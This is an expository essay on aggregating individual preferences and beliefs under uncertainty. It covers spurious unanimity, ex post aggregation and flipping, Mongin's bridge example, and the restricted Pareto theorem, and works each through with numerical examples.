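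If the observer does combine people's opinions, the decision can depend on the method. Hammond recalls in the interview that he once recommended a weighted geometric mean over an arithmetic one. With equal weights, geometric pooling takes the square root of the product of Ann's and Bob's odds. Their odds on a dry summer are 9 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the pooled odds are √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5, which is a probability of 0.6. The channel is then worth 7 × 0.6 − 4 = 0.2, and the observer approves it.

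Hammond's reason was that geometric pooling gives the same result whether people learn something before or after the observer combines their opinions. If a forecast doubles everyone's odds on a dry summer, geometric pooling gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent, in either order. Arithmetic averaging gives 64 percent if the updating comes first and 71 percent if the averaging comes first. This is an advantage when everyone receives the same news, but it doesn't show that the farmers' opinions deserve equal weight, or any weight if the observer has a good weather model.

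### Describing consequences more finely

Another objection is that what the ex post school treats as a final consequence can itself be uncertain. How badly Ann fares in "a wet summer with the channel", for example, may depend on her soil, the price of wheat and much else. As Mongin explains, the school therefore seems to apply the Pareto principle to something it should treat as another prospect. He credits this objection to the philosopher John Broome, who raised it in 1990 and 1991, and to Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse.

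Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, showed that the social ranking can reverse when a group analyses the same decision in more detail, even though every individual's preferences stay the same. They call this *flipping*, because the ranking may keep reversing as the group adds information. We can reconstruct the argument by describing the channel at three levels of detail.

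In the coarsest description, "dig the channel" is a single consequence with no uncertainty. Ann values it at 6.2 and Bob at 3.8, so its social utility is 10 and the observer approves it. As we saw, when dry and wet summers are separate states, the observer values it at −0.15 and rejects it.

Now suppose the effect of a wet summer on Ann depends on whether the soil under her fields is clay or sand. Clay holds the water and ruins her crop, which gives her a utility of −12. Sand lets the water through, which gives her a utility of 8. Ann thinks there is a 90 percent chance of clay, so a wet summer is worth 0.9 × (−12) + 0.1 × 8 = −10 to her, as before. Bob thinks there is a 10 percent chance of clay, but her soil makes no difference to him. Both consider the soil independent of the weather.

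| | Ann's probability | Bob's probability | Average | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| Wet, clay | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.085 | −12 | 6 | −6 |
| Wet, sand | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.365 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Ann and Bob still expect 6.2 and 3.8. But the observer's expected social utility is now 0.55 × 3 + 0.085 × (−6) + 0.365 × 14 = 6.25, so the observer approves the channel again.

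The reversal happens because Ann's −10 for a wet summer already depended on her opinion about the soil. When the table left out the soil, the observer unknowingly accepted this opinion. In the finer table, the observer replaces it with an average. Bob, who expects sand, contributes most of the average probability of a wet summer, so the observer's probability of clay given a wet summer is only about 19 percent. This raises Ann's expected utility for a wet summer from −10 to about 4.

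The ex ante principle doesn't have this problem, since each person's expected utility is the same at every level of detail. Mongin and Pivato suggest that if the ex ante principle prevails despite its faults, it will be because there is no genuine ex post alternative.

### Fixing the level of description

An ex post observer could stop the reversals by keeping to one level of description. But if that level is chosen arbitrarily, the verdict is arbitrary too. Someone who wants the channel can treat digging it as a single consequence, while an opponent can separate wet summers from dry ones but leave out the soil.

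A less arbitrary rule is for the observer to keep adding detail until the only details left out are ones that nobody cares about or whose probability everyone, including the observer, agrees on. These can't change the result, because a missing detail matters only if someone cares about it and the observer would give it a different probability from theirs. In the example, the soil would make no difference if Ann, Bob and the observer all put the chance of clay at 90 percent, whatever the weather.

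This rule fits the school's concern with differing probabilities, but it is hard to apply. Savage distinguished a simplified "small world" model of a decision from a description of everything that matters, and nobody has written down the full description. An observer can look for important disagreements but cannot know that none remain. The social ranking may therefore change with further investigation, and the verdict on a close case such as the channel deserves little confidence.

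Flipping is more troubling for people who hope to derive social utilities directly from individuals' preferences. These utilities are free of disputed beliefs only if the consequences include everything people disagree about. The problem also extends beyond the ex post school. *The Instability of Robust Aggregation* (Hild 2001) examines how refining the consequences this way affects a different method, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi.

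### Broome's principle of personal good

Broome connects social good with what is good for each person instead of what each person prefers. Under his *principle of personal good*, which he set out in *Weighing Goods* (1991), two prospects are equally good if they are equally good for everyone. If one prospect is at least as good as the other for everyone and better for someone, it is better.

This has the same form as strong Pareto, but preferences and personal good can differ. Mongin's example is a smoker who prefers to keep smoking although stopping would be better for him overall. False beliefs can also make them differ. Ann may want the channel because she is sure the summer will be dry, but her confidence does not make the channel good for her.

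Broome can apply his principle to uncertain prospects without running into the impossibility theorem. If personal and social good both follow expected utility, the theorem requires the same probabilities for everyone. That is unreasonable to demand of people's beliefs, but much more reasonable to demand of a theory of what is good for them. Someone judging whether the channel is good for Ann and for Bob should use the same weather forecast for both.

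If a dry summer has a single probability q and the utilities in the first table measure good, the channel is good for Ann only if q is above 10/18 (55.6 percent) and good for Bob only if q is below 6/11 (54.5 percent). No value of q makes it good for both, so the principle never requires the observer to favour it. If q is 55 percent, the channel is slightly bad for both, so the principle requires the observer to reject it.

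The principle also avoids flipping if the observer uses the same probabilities at every level of detail. The value of a wet summer for Ann must then be calculated with the probability of clay used in the overall assessment, not with her own estimate. The observer has to do this even before adding soil to the table, and so again has to find out which beliefs Ann's numbers are based on.

Two difficulties remain. First, someone has to supply the shared probabilities, as in the ex post approach, and also judge what is good for people who may disagree. Second, when the channel is good for one farmer and bad for the other, the observer must compare the gain with the loss. Broome holds that quantities of people's good get their meaning in a way that makes their total equal the general good. If so, we can't find out whether the channel is worthwhile by measuring each farmer's good independently and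 adding the figures. In an online discussion, the philosopher Jake Nebel rejects this view and prefers to think that there is an independent way to compare people's well-being.

### Deciding as a fully informed observer would

The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives a reason to overrule unanimous preferences even when everyone assigns the same probabilities. In *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2010), he argues that if an observer knows they would choose a particular option with full information, whatever the facts turn out to be, they should choose it now.

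Suppose everyone agrees that a coin is fair, and the observer can either give Ann and Bob 40 units of well-being each or let a toss of the coin determine their well-being. In each pair of brackets, Ann's well-being comes first and Bob's second.

| | Heads | Tails | Observer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | (40, 40) | (40, 40) | 40 |
| Joint gamble | (100, 100) | (0, 0) | 50 |
| Split gamble | (100, 0) | (0, 100) | 25 |

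Each person expects 50 from either gamble and prefers both to the safe option. But an observer who cares enough about equality would rather see two people at 40 than one at 100 and one at 0. This observer rejects the split gamble because they know before the toss that its outcome will be worse than the safe option, whichever side lands up. That reasoning doesn't rule out the joint gamble, which the observer would favour after heads but not after tails. Since Ann and Bob always end up equally well off under the joint gamble, Fleurbaey sees no reason to depart from their common attitude to risk.

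His criterion gives both verdicts. For each outcome, the observer finds the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of these levels. The last column uses square roots to represent concern for equality. For the outcome (100, 0), the average of √100 and √0 is 5, so the level is 5² = 25. A simpler rule would average the square roots over people and states without squaring the result for each state. It would give the joint gamble a score of 5 and the safe option about 6.3, so the observer would reject a gamble that both people want and that creates no inequality.

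One objection is that Ann and Bob have the same chances in the split gamble and both understand the risk. By choosing the safe option, the observer gives each of them a prospect they consider worse. In Fleurbaey's favor, they agree only because neither knows who will lose, and the loser would withdraw consent on finding out. How much this matters depends on whether one thinks a fair chance of winning is itself a benefit to the person who loses. An observer who considers only total well-being would accept the gamble, since its total is 100 and the safe option's is 80.

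The principle is easier to accept for the duel, where even an observer who only adds up utilities prefers peace whichever man would win. The channel is a harder case. Someone with full information would favour it in a dry summer but, if the soil is clay, oppose it in a wet one, so the observer still has to decide how likely each is.

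## Mongin's argument that agreement needs shared reasons

The ex post school overrules some unanimous preferences because it wants the social observer to maximise expected social utility. Mongin raised a different objection to the Pareto principle in his 1997 paper on spurious unanimity. He argued that the observer need not follow a unanimous preference when people's reasons for it conflict. This argument applies whether or not the options are uncertain.

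### Where the observer's reasons come from

Mongin thinks any defensible version of the Pareto principle has to respect three claims.

- The observer needs reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option above the other.
- People's preferences between the options are not, in themselves, reasons for the observer.
- The observer may draw only on people's preferences and their reasons for them.

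The last claim expresses the individualism of the Pareto principle. The observer must be "non-creative", Mongin's word for not adding ideals of their own. Economists usually let a Paretian observer consider only preferences, so Mongin lets the observer consider more than is usual.

Since bare preferences aren't reasons, the observer's reasons must come from people's own reasons. If those agree, the observer can adopt them. If they conflict, the observer needs a rule for deciding between them, and people's preferences and reasons don't provide one. The observer is therefore not committed to the common preference or to the opposite one, since either commitment would require such a rule. An observer who still favours the option everyone prefers has sided with some people's reasons against other people's, so the unanimity doesn't justify the choice.

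Mongin supports the claim about bare preferences with examples. Someone who likes books can't justify spending more on libraries just by mentioning this taste, and the taste doesn't gain authority if everyone happens to share it. In another example, everyone prefers one route for a motorway without having considered its effect on the environment.

These examples support a weaker claim than the one Mongin states. He himself calls tastes "one consideration to be balanced against others", which makes them a reason, though not a conclusive one. On the weaker claim, a unanimous preference counts for something even when people's reasons conflict, but other considerations can outweigh it. That would still be enough to reject the Pareto principle, which treats unanimity as decisive.

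### The bridge between L and T

Mongin's main example is a proposed bridge over the river between two countries, L and T. L is poor, peaceful and proud of its traditional crafts and farming. T has grown rich quickly, damaging its traditions and environment. One group in L expects the bridge to bring in large numbers of people and large amounts of goods and technology from T, and hopes this will end a way of life they consider backward. The other group loves this way of life. They think L is too small to interest T's businesses, and that the bridge will therefore only make life a little more convenient. An international organisation will build the bridge as soon as the people of L agree.

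We can call the groups modernisers and traditionalists and give them utilities, with 0 for no bridge.

| | Utility if the old way of life disappears | Utility if it survives | Probability that it disappears | Expected utility of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernisers | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Traditionalists | −10 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin holds that the organisation should not use this agreement to justify funding it. The modernisers want the bridge mainly because of what they expect it to do, and the traditionalists would have a reason to oppose it if they expected the same.

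With these numbers, both groups would still want the bridge if everyone thought the old way of life had less than a 1/6 chance of disappearing. In the duel, no probability they shared could make both duellists want to fight. The organisation could therefore look into what T's businesses are planning. If the traditionalists turn out to be right, the bridge benefits everyone. But by commissioning such a study, the organisation stops relying on the Pareto principle, which requires it to accept the agreement as it stands.

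### How differing beliefs produce such cases

Mongin also gives a general recipe for spurious unanimity. Take an event E and two consequences, c and c′. Act a leads to c if E happens and to c′ otherwise. Act b does the reverse. A person's expected utility for a, minus their expected utility for b, is:

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)]

This is positive if the person thinks E is more likely than not and prefers c. It is also positive if the person thinks E is less likely than not and prefers c′, because both brackets are then negative. These two people therefore both prefer a, although they disagree on both points.

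In the bridge example, let E be an influx from T, c the loss of the old way of life and c′ its survival. The difference is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 for the modernisers and (−0.8) × (−12) = 9.6 for the traditionalists. Mongin calls this construction the bridge example in algebraic language, but the two don't match exactly. Act a is building the bridge. Act b has to destroy the old way of life if there is no influx, so it differs from leaving the bridge unbuilt. It would be something like a government plan to keep out T's goods if they start pouring in, and to modernise the country by decree if they don't.

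In Savage's framework, the recipe works for any disagreement about the probability of E, even when both people put it on the same side of 50 percent. Suppose Ann and Bob are sharing lunch. She prefers soup and he prefers salad. She thinks rain is 90 percent likely and he thinks it is 80 percent likely. A spinner that has nothing to do with the weather has 60 percent of its face marked. Let F be the event that it rains and the spinner stops in the marked part. Ann gives F a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and Bob gives it 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Both prefer "soup if F, salad otherwise" to "salad if F, soup otherwise", since each thinks this gives them a better than even chance of the lunch they like.

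There are infinitely many such cases, because the marked part could cover any share of the face between about 55.6 and 62.5 percent. If Bob's probability for rain were 89 percent, the share could still be anywhere between about 55.6 and 56.2 percent. If both people thought rain unlikely, we could use "no rain" instead. Savage's axioms guarantee that events can be divided this finely even without a spinner. So whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of consequences in opposite orders, they will agree for conflicting reasons about infinitely many pairs of acts. Mongin sketches this result but does not prove it in full.

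The result shows that a Pareto principle applied to all acts can't avoid spurious cases unless people's beliefs are identical or their tastes are never opposed. It doesn't show how often such cases arise in real decisions, because Savage's theory counts every conceivable assignment of consequences to states as an act, and nobody is ever offered most of these acts.

Mongin suspected that other theories of choice would have the same problem if they treat beliefs and desires as independent and cover enough acts, but he did not investigate this. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies a related rule for people whose beliefs are imprecise. The rule says that if everyone judges that X is not at least as good as Y, society must judge so too. It also leads to a severe impossibility result. This fits Mongin's suspicion, but such a result alone doesn't show that people's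 reasons conflict.

### Why the observer need not be Bayesian

An observer can escape the impossibility theorem by adding up everyone's expected utilities without forming probabilities of their own. Mongin's argument from reasons still applies to this observer, because it assumes only that the observer needs reasons and must get them from the individuals.

An observer who adds 8.2 and 0.8 in the bridge example gets a total of 9 in favour of building. On Mongin's view, the observer must explain why this total is a reason to build, since most of the 8.2 depends on one group's belief that the old way of life will probably disappear, and the 0.8 depends on the other group's belief that it will probably survive. A defender of the Pareto principle could reply that adding is hardly arbitrary here, because the total is positive for any positive weights on the two groups. The two sides then disagree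 about whether someone's overall assessment still counts as a reason once we know that its grounds contradict someone else's.

Mongin admits that his argument is less sharp than a theorem, and expects some readers to treat it as a supplement to the impossibility result. The argument's advantage is that it gives a reason to drop the Pareto principle without first showing that a social observer must be Bayesian.

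### Cynics, sentimentalists and ordinary compromise

In another version of the bridge example, everybody knows what will happen. The traditional way of life will disappear from L, and the lives of the poor will become more convenient. The "cynics" want the traditions gone but would rather not help the poor, who might then demand more political influence. The "sentimentalists" want to help the poor but would rather keep the traditions. Suppose their utilities are as follows.

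| | Traditions disappear | Life becomes easier for the poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynics | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Sentimentalists | −2 | 5 | 3 |

Both groups support the bridge, although each would remove the other's favourite consequence if it could. Mongin concludes that their agreement doesn't bind the observer, who still has to decide whether each consequence is good or bad. Since the ex post school accepts the Pareto principle when there is no uncertainty, he thinks this example counts against that school as well.

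This version of the argument may prove too much. If Ann sells Bob her bicycle for €100, she likes getting the money and dislikes losing the bicycle, while Bob likes getting the bicycle and dislikes losing the money. Their reasons are opposed just as the cynics' and sentimentalists' are, yet it would be strange to say that an observer has no reason to favour the sale. Political parties also make deals in which each accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants. Nobody in these cases has made a mistake, whereas at least one man in the duel is badly wrong about his chances, and both sides can be just as pleased with the deal afterwards.

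Mongin could answer with the *principle of compatible welfare*, which he thinks deserves serious consideration. Under this principle, the observer should choose an option that gives everyone more welfare than the alternative. The principle would support the sale of the bicycle without treating preferences as reasons. It might not support the bridge, because the cynics and sentimentalists seem to care about what kind of country L should be, and not only about their own welfare. Mongin's argument is therefore more persuasive for views about public matters than for private exchange, although he presents it as completely general.

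His definition of spurious unanimity is also too broad. He calls unanimity genuine only if people also agree on their reasons, so any difference in reasons would make it spurious. Suppose one villager wants a bridge to visit her sister and another wants it to sell cheese, and neither minds the other's plans. Their reasons differ, but an observer can accept both. Mongin's argument works only when the observer can't accept everyone's reasons together. This fits the summary at the end of his paper, which describes spurious unanimity as resting on *opposite* reasons.

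Sher (2020) takes Mongin's idea further in *How perspective-based aggregation undermines the Pareto principle*. Sher argues that the observer should consider people's whole perspectives, including the criteria and principles behind their preferences, and that doing so naturally leads to violating the Pareto principle.

A choice between two designs for a library shows how this can happen. Ann gives appearance 80 percent of the weight and practicality 20 percent. Compared with the old design, she scores the new one +5 for appearance and −5 for practicality, so its total is 4 − 1 = 3. Bob's weights and scores are the reverse, so his total is also 3. If the observer averages their weights and their scores separately, the new design's total is 0, and even a small extra cost would make the observer reject it. The arithmetic is the same as for Raiffa's experts, with weights on criteria in place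 of probabilities.

### Consent and democratic sovereignty

One reply to Mongin is that a unanimous decision is binding whatever people's reasons are. Under the principle of *democratic sovereignty*, political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. If everyone in L votes for the bridge, it may seem that the government should build it without asking why.

Mongin largely accepts this, but he denies that it supports the Pareto principle, since a vote isn't the same as a preference. Everyone might vote for the same presidential candidate for strategic reasons, even though many prefer someone else and a few think this candidate is the worst. Democratic sovereignty would then make the result legitimate, but the Pareto principle would not apply. Mongin thinks conflicting reasons probably cause some trouble for democratic sovereignty, though not enough to call it into question.

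Broome separates the two principles in a similar way. A democratic principle connects people's preferences with what should come about. He calls the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it connects people's preferences with the general good, which he thinks should depend on what is good for each person. On this view, the people of L may have a right to their bridge even if their agreement is no evidence that the bridge is good. An observer who has only surveyed their preferences can't appeal to this right, because nobody has yet decided anything.

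The French economist Alain Wolfelsperger defended the Pareto principle more directly in 2001 by appealing to liberalism. He argued that an observer must treat each person as the only judge of their own well-being, and should therefore use people's actual preferences rather than the ones they would have if better informed.

Mongin (2008), in *Le libéralisme, deus ex machina de l'économie du bien-être*, replies that this formula has two possible meanings. The first is that only the individual can judge what his well-being consists in. Mongin thinks this is false as a general claim, since a doctor can sometimes judge a patient's well-being competently too. The second is that only the individual may decide whether to pursue his well-being. Liberals believe this, and will let someone use cannabis even if he thinks it is bad for him. But this view doesn't depend on whether people's choices make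 them better off, so it can't show that satisfying preferences increases welfare.

Mongin concedes, however, that one could base the Pareto principle on freedom instead of welfare. On this view, which he attributes to Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, satisfying people's preferences matters because of the freedom that comes with it. Mongin thinks this is worth trying. If it succeeded, it would undermine his 1997 claim that preferences are not in themselves reasons for the observer, since respect for freedom would give preferences weight whatever grounds people had for them.

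Respect for people's freedom is a better reason for not interfering with them than for helping them. It might forbid the authorities to stop the duel, but it doesn't require an observer to rank the duel above peace or an international organisation to pay for a bridge.

### Is it paternalistic to look behind agreement?

A related reply is that an observer who disregards a unanimous preference treats people as unable to judge for themselves. Nehring (2005) develops this reply in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* when discussing group decisions, but does not direct it at Mongin's argument.

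In Nehring's example, two partners consider an investment whose profits they would share equally. It returns ten times the outlay if two independent conditions are both met and nothing otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of success is above 10 percent.

| | Probability of condition 1 | Probability of condition 2 | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
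| Partner 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average for each condition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both partners reject the investment, but an observer who averages their probabilities for each condition and multiplies the averages gets 25 percent and would accept it. Nehring assumes that the partners already know each other's opinions and still disagree. An observer who insists that 25 percent is the right probability is therefore telling both partners that they should change their minds, although they already know everything that figure is based on.

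Nehring gives two defences of following the partners. The *pluralist* defence is that rational people can have different priors, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is irrational. The *liberal* defence is that people have a right to make mistakes in matters that concern only their own interests. He thinks the case for the Pareto principle is strong in such situations.

Mongin has a partial answer, because his observer only declines to treat the agreement as a justification and doesn't replace anyone's judgement. This answer helps less in practice than in a philosophical discussion. An organisation that doesn't fund the bridge leaves the people of L with an outcome they all consider worse, whatever reasons it gives.

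The charge of paternalism is weaker for the duel. A paternalist usually claims to know better than the person he overrules, but an observer can doubt the duellists' agreement without knowing who is the better shot, just by seeing that they can't both be right about their chances.

Nehring himself thinks the Pareto principle loses its force when people share a responsibility instead of an interest. Suppose the two partners are trustees managing a child's money. Their preferences then matter only as information about what would be best for the child. A right to make mistakes can't justify the principle here either, because trustees have no such right with someone else's money.

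Nehring's court example has the same structure. A defendant must pay damages only if he had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. Each of three judges thinks that one of these conditions is not met, but each picks a different one. They all reject damages, even though for each condition, two of the three judges think it is met. Nehring argues that if the conditions are independent questions, the judges' opinions on them contain all the relevant information, so their unanimity about the verdict need not carry additional weight.

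Nehring notices an odd consequence, which is that a single trustee with either partner's opinions would be right to refuse the investment, but the two trustees together might be right to make it. He suggests that a group that shares a responsibility may have to form beliefs that none of its members hold. Readers who find this hard to accept have a reason to keep the Pareto principle even for trustees.

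His distinction doesn't settle the bridge example. The people of L are mostly deciding about their own lives, which favours following their preferences. But they are also deciding what kind of country their children will inherit, and in that decision they are more like trustees.

### Describing reasons at different levels

People whose reasons conflict at one level of description may agree at another. Both duellists could say "I will probably win", and everyone in L could say "the bridge will make this a better country". Mongin accepts that people might share their underlying reasons under some descriptions, but he sets this possibility aside by counting only the reasons that expected utility theory allows.

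That standard leaves open how finely to describe the states and consequences. Nehring's partners agree that the investment has a 9 percent chance of success. If success and failure are the only states, the partners have the same probabilities and tastes, so their unanimity is genuine, but if the observer distinguishes the two conditions, their reasons conflict.

The same difficulty arises for Isaac Levi's method. Mongin lists Levi among those who would restrict the Pareto principle instead of abandoning it. Levi's *Pareto unanimity and consensus* (1997, first published as an article in 1990) responds to the impossibility result of Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish. In Hild's description, the observer combines each person's probabilities with every person's utilities and consults all the resulting hypothetical people as well as the real ones.

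With the numbers for the bridge, this gives four assessments.

| | With the modernisers' beliefs | With the traditionalists' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Modernisers' tastes** | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| **Traditionalists' tastes** | −7.6 | 0.8 |

The unanimity disappears, because someone with the traditionalists' tastes and the modernisers' beliefs would oppose the bridge. If the two groups had shared the same beliefs and tastes, all four numbers would have been the same. Levi's method thus lets the observer detect conflicting reasons without deciding whose beliefs are correct.

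But the result of the test depends on how finely we describe the options. If we treat "build the bridge" as a single consequence with no uncertainty, the modernisers value it at 8.2 and the traditionalists at 0.8 whichever beliefs we give them, so the agreement passes the test. Hild proves that Levi's method must ignore the hypothetical people altogether to avoid reversals when the group describes its options in more detail. The method then reduces to ordinary ex ante aggregation.

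According to Hild, Levi replied in private correspondence that choosing the right level of description might itself be an ethical and political judgement. Hild objects that people would then disagree about the level too, and might have economic incentives to do so. He compares the observer to a chief executive who reads a secretary's summaries of expert reports. If the executive's decision depends on how much detail a summary includes, the secretary can influence the decision by leaving things out.

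Mongin's distinction between genuine and spurious unanimity has the same weakness, but some descriptions are still better than others. An observer who already knows about a conflict can't remove it by using vaguer words. If two opponents each say "I will probably win", they seem to share a reason, but they disagree about who will win.

It is harder to say what the observer should conclude from the partners' conflict. If either partner is right about both conditions, the chance of success is 9 percent and they should refuse. If each is right about the condition he considers likely, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent and they should invest. If each is right about the condition he considers unlikely, the chance is 1 percent and they should refuse. An observer who knows only that both partners want to refuse can't distinguish these cases. An observer who asks for their reasons still has to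 judge which partner knows more about each condition.

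## Restricting the principle to agreed probabilities

In 2004, Gilboa and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require an observer to judge whose reasons for a unanimous preference are sound. The observer must follow the preference only if people assign the same probabilities to everything that affects the choice. Like Harsanyi's theorem, this rule makes the observer's utilities a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. It also makes the observer's probabilities a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities, even for events they disagree about.

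### The restricted Pareto condition

We can call an event *agreed* if everyone in the group gives it the same probability. Gilboa and colleagues call an act a *lottery* if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its possible outcomes. Suppose Ann thinks rain tomorrow is 80 percent likely and Bob thinks it is 20 percent likely, but both think a coin is fair. "Soup if heads, salad if tails" is then a lottery, while "soup if it rains, salad otherwise" is not.

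The *restricted Pareto condition* applies Pareto indifference only to lotteries. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the observer must be indifferent too. The condition does not apply to the duel, because the two men disagree about who would win.

Suppose the individuals and the observer all maximise subjective expected utility. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the restricted condition holds exactly when there are weights v and w such that, for every event E:

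P₀(E) = v₁P₁(E) + v₂P₂(E) + … + vₙPₙ(E), where the v's add up to 1

U₀ = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ (up to a constant)

If none of the belief weights is negative, the first line describes *linear pooling*, a weighted arithmetic average of people's probabilities. The second line is Harsanyi's conclusion, which is expected because lotteries in this sense work just like the gambles with known odds in his theorem. It is more surprising that a condition about agreed events also restricts the observer's beliefs about rain.

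### How agreed events constrain beliefs about disputed ones

Suppose Ann and Bob also disagree about whether the local football team will win tomorrow. Ann thinks a win is 20 percent likely and Bob thinks it is 80 percent likely. Both consider the coin unrelated to the weather and the match. Now take the event "heads and it rains, or tails and the team wins". Ann gives it a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Bob gives it 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. They agree on the probability of this event even though they disagree about how likely rain is and how likely the team is to win.

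The observer must also give this event a probability of one half, as the proof below shows. So if the observer treats the coin as Ann and Bob do, the observer's probabilities for rain and for a win must add up to 1. For example, an observer who puts rain at 65 percent must put a win at 35 percent.

Similar reasoning applies to other events. Suppose Ann thinks a train strike is 60 percent likely and Bob thinks it is 40 percent likely. Each of these figures is two thirds of the way from that person's probability for a win to their probability for rain. The observer's probability for a strike must also be two thirds of the way from 35 to 65 percent, which is 55 percent. In all three of the observer's figures, Ann's opinion has a weight of 75 percent and Bob's has 25 percent.

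With two people, the observer can choose a probability for one event they disagree about, and that choice determines the observer's probabilities for all other events. An observer who trusts Ann about the weather and Bob about football violates the condition.

### The proof

The proof assumes that probabilities are *nonatomic*, meaning that any event with positive probability can be split into less likely ones. For each event, we can list the probabilities that different people give it, such as (0.8, 0.2) for rain. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026), which reproduces part of the proof, states the key tool, Aleksei Lyapunov's theorem. The theorem implies that the set of all such lists is convex, so any weighted average of two events' lists is the list of some event. In the example, the coin provided such an event, but the theorem guarantees that one exists even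 without a coin.

Suppose everyone gives E a probability of one half, but the observer gives it less. Take two consequences x and y such that the observer prefers x. Act a gives x if E happens and y otherwise, and act b does the reverse. Each individual sees an even chance of x or y in both acts, so each is indifferent between them whatever their tastes. Both acts are lotteries, so the restricted principle requires the observer to be indifferent too. But the observer thinks b is more likely to give x and so prefers b, which is a contradiction. The same argument with the acts swapped rules out a probability above one half.

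**Events with the same list.** Suppose each individual gives E and F the same probability, but the observer gives E 0.7 and F 0.6, and so gives "not F" 0.4. By Lyapunov's theorem, there is an event whose probability is halfway between those of E and "not F" for the observer and for every individual. An individual who gives E and F probability p gives this event half of p + (1 − p), which is one half. The observer gives it half of 0.7 + 0.4, which is 0.55. The previous step rules this out.

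The observer's probability for an event therefore depends only on the individuals' probabilities for it. By Lyapunov's theorem again, averaging two lists of the individuals' probabilities also averages the observer's two corresponding probabilities, so the relationship is linear. Everyone, including the observer, gives an impossible event probability 0 and a certain event probability 1, so the formula has no constant term and its weights add up to 1.

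Lyapunov's theorem also lets us divide the states into events that everyone agrees have, say, 20, 30 and 50 percent probabilities. The observer must accept these figures, because the observer's probabilities are a weighted average of everyone's, and an average of identical numbers is that same number. Any gamble with known odds therefore corresponds to an act whose outcomes have those odds according to everyone, including the observer. Harsanyi's theorem then gives the formula for utilities.

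Without the assumption that events can be divided, rain and no rain could be the only two states. Ann and Bob would then agree only about the probabilities of events that are certain or impossible, so the only lotteries would be acts with the same consequence in both states. The condition would place no limit on the observer's probability for rain.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not require the weights to be positive. An observer could give Ann's beliefs a weight of 1.2 and Bob's a weight of −0.2. Suppose Ann and Bob both give one event a probability of 50 percent, and Ann gives a second event 51 percent while Bob gives it 60 percent. Both think the second event is more likely, but the observer gives it a probability of 1.2 × 0.51 − 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.492, less than the 0.5 the observer gives the first. Utilities can have negative weights too, so an observer who subtracts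 Bob's utility from Ann's satisfies the restricted condition.

In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) use a condition called *Dichotomous Pareto*. It applies to pairs of acts that have the same two possible outcomes, where everyone, including the observer, agrees which outcome is better. People can prefer one act to the other only because they think it is more likely to lead to the better outcome. If they all prefer it, the observer must prefer it too. The observer's beliefs are then a weighted average of the individuals' beliefs, with no negative weights.

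Even so, the observer could give Ann's beliefs all the weight. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem allows dictatorial rules, and say that stronger conditions, like those of Harsanyi and Mongin, would make every weight positive. They worry that a president elected by a narrow majority might cite the impossibility theorems as a reason not to represent everyone, and reply that their theorem shows everyone's beliefs and tastes can be combined. But a president who ignored half the country could still satisfy the restricted condition.

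### How a decision can depend on the weights

Suppose Ann and Bob are deciding whether to move the town's market to a new site. The government may build a ring road past the new site. Ann sells cheese, and moving would gain her customers if the road were built but lose her customers if it weren't. Bob lives next to the new site and would enjoy a quiet market nearby, but not the traffic from the road. Leaving the market where it is gives each of them a utility of 0.

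| | Road | No road | Expected utility of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 8 | −9 | |
| Bob's utility | −3 | 4 | |
| **Sum** | **5** | **−5** | |
| Ann's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| Bob's probability | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Both want to move the market, but they disagree about how likely the road is, so the restricted condition does not require the observer to prefer moving. If the observer counts their utilities equally and gives Ann's beliefs a weight of v, the observer's probability of the road is 0.2 + 0.6v, and moving is worth 6v − 3.

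| Weight on Ann's beliefs | Probability of the road | Value of moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −3 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 3 |

The observer approves the move only if Ann's beliefs get more than half the weight. That threshold depends on the utility weights. If Bob's utilities count double, moving is worth 2 with the road and −1 without it, so an observer who weighs Ann's and Bob's beliefs equally values the move at 0.5 and approves it.

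The belief weights and the utility weights need not match. If Bob plans roads for a living, the observer can rely mostly on his probability for the road while counting his interests no more than Ann's.

### Reasonable beliefs and deliberation

Billot and Qu propose another restriction, the *belief-proof Pareto condition*, in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2021). It limits unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. They prove that this condition is equivalent to averaging beliefs and utilities separately, with no negative weights, in both Savage's framework and Anscombe and Aumann's.

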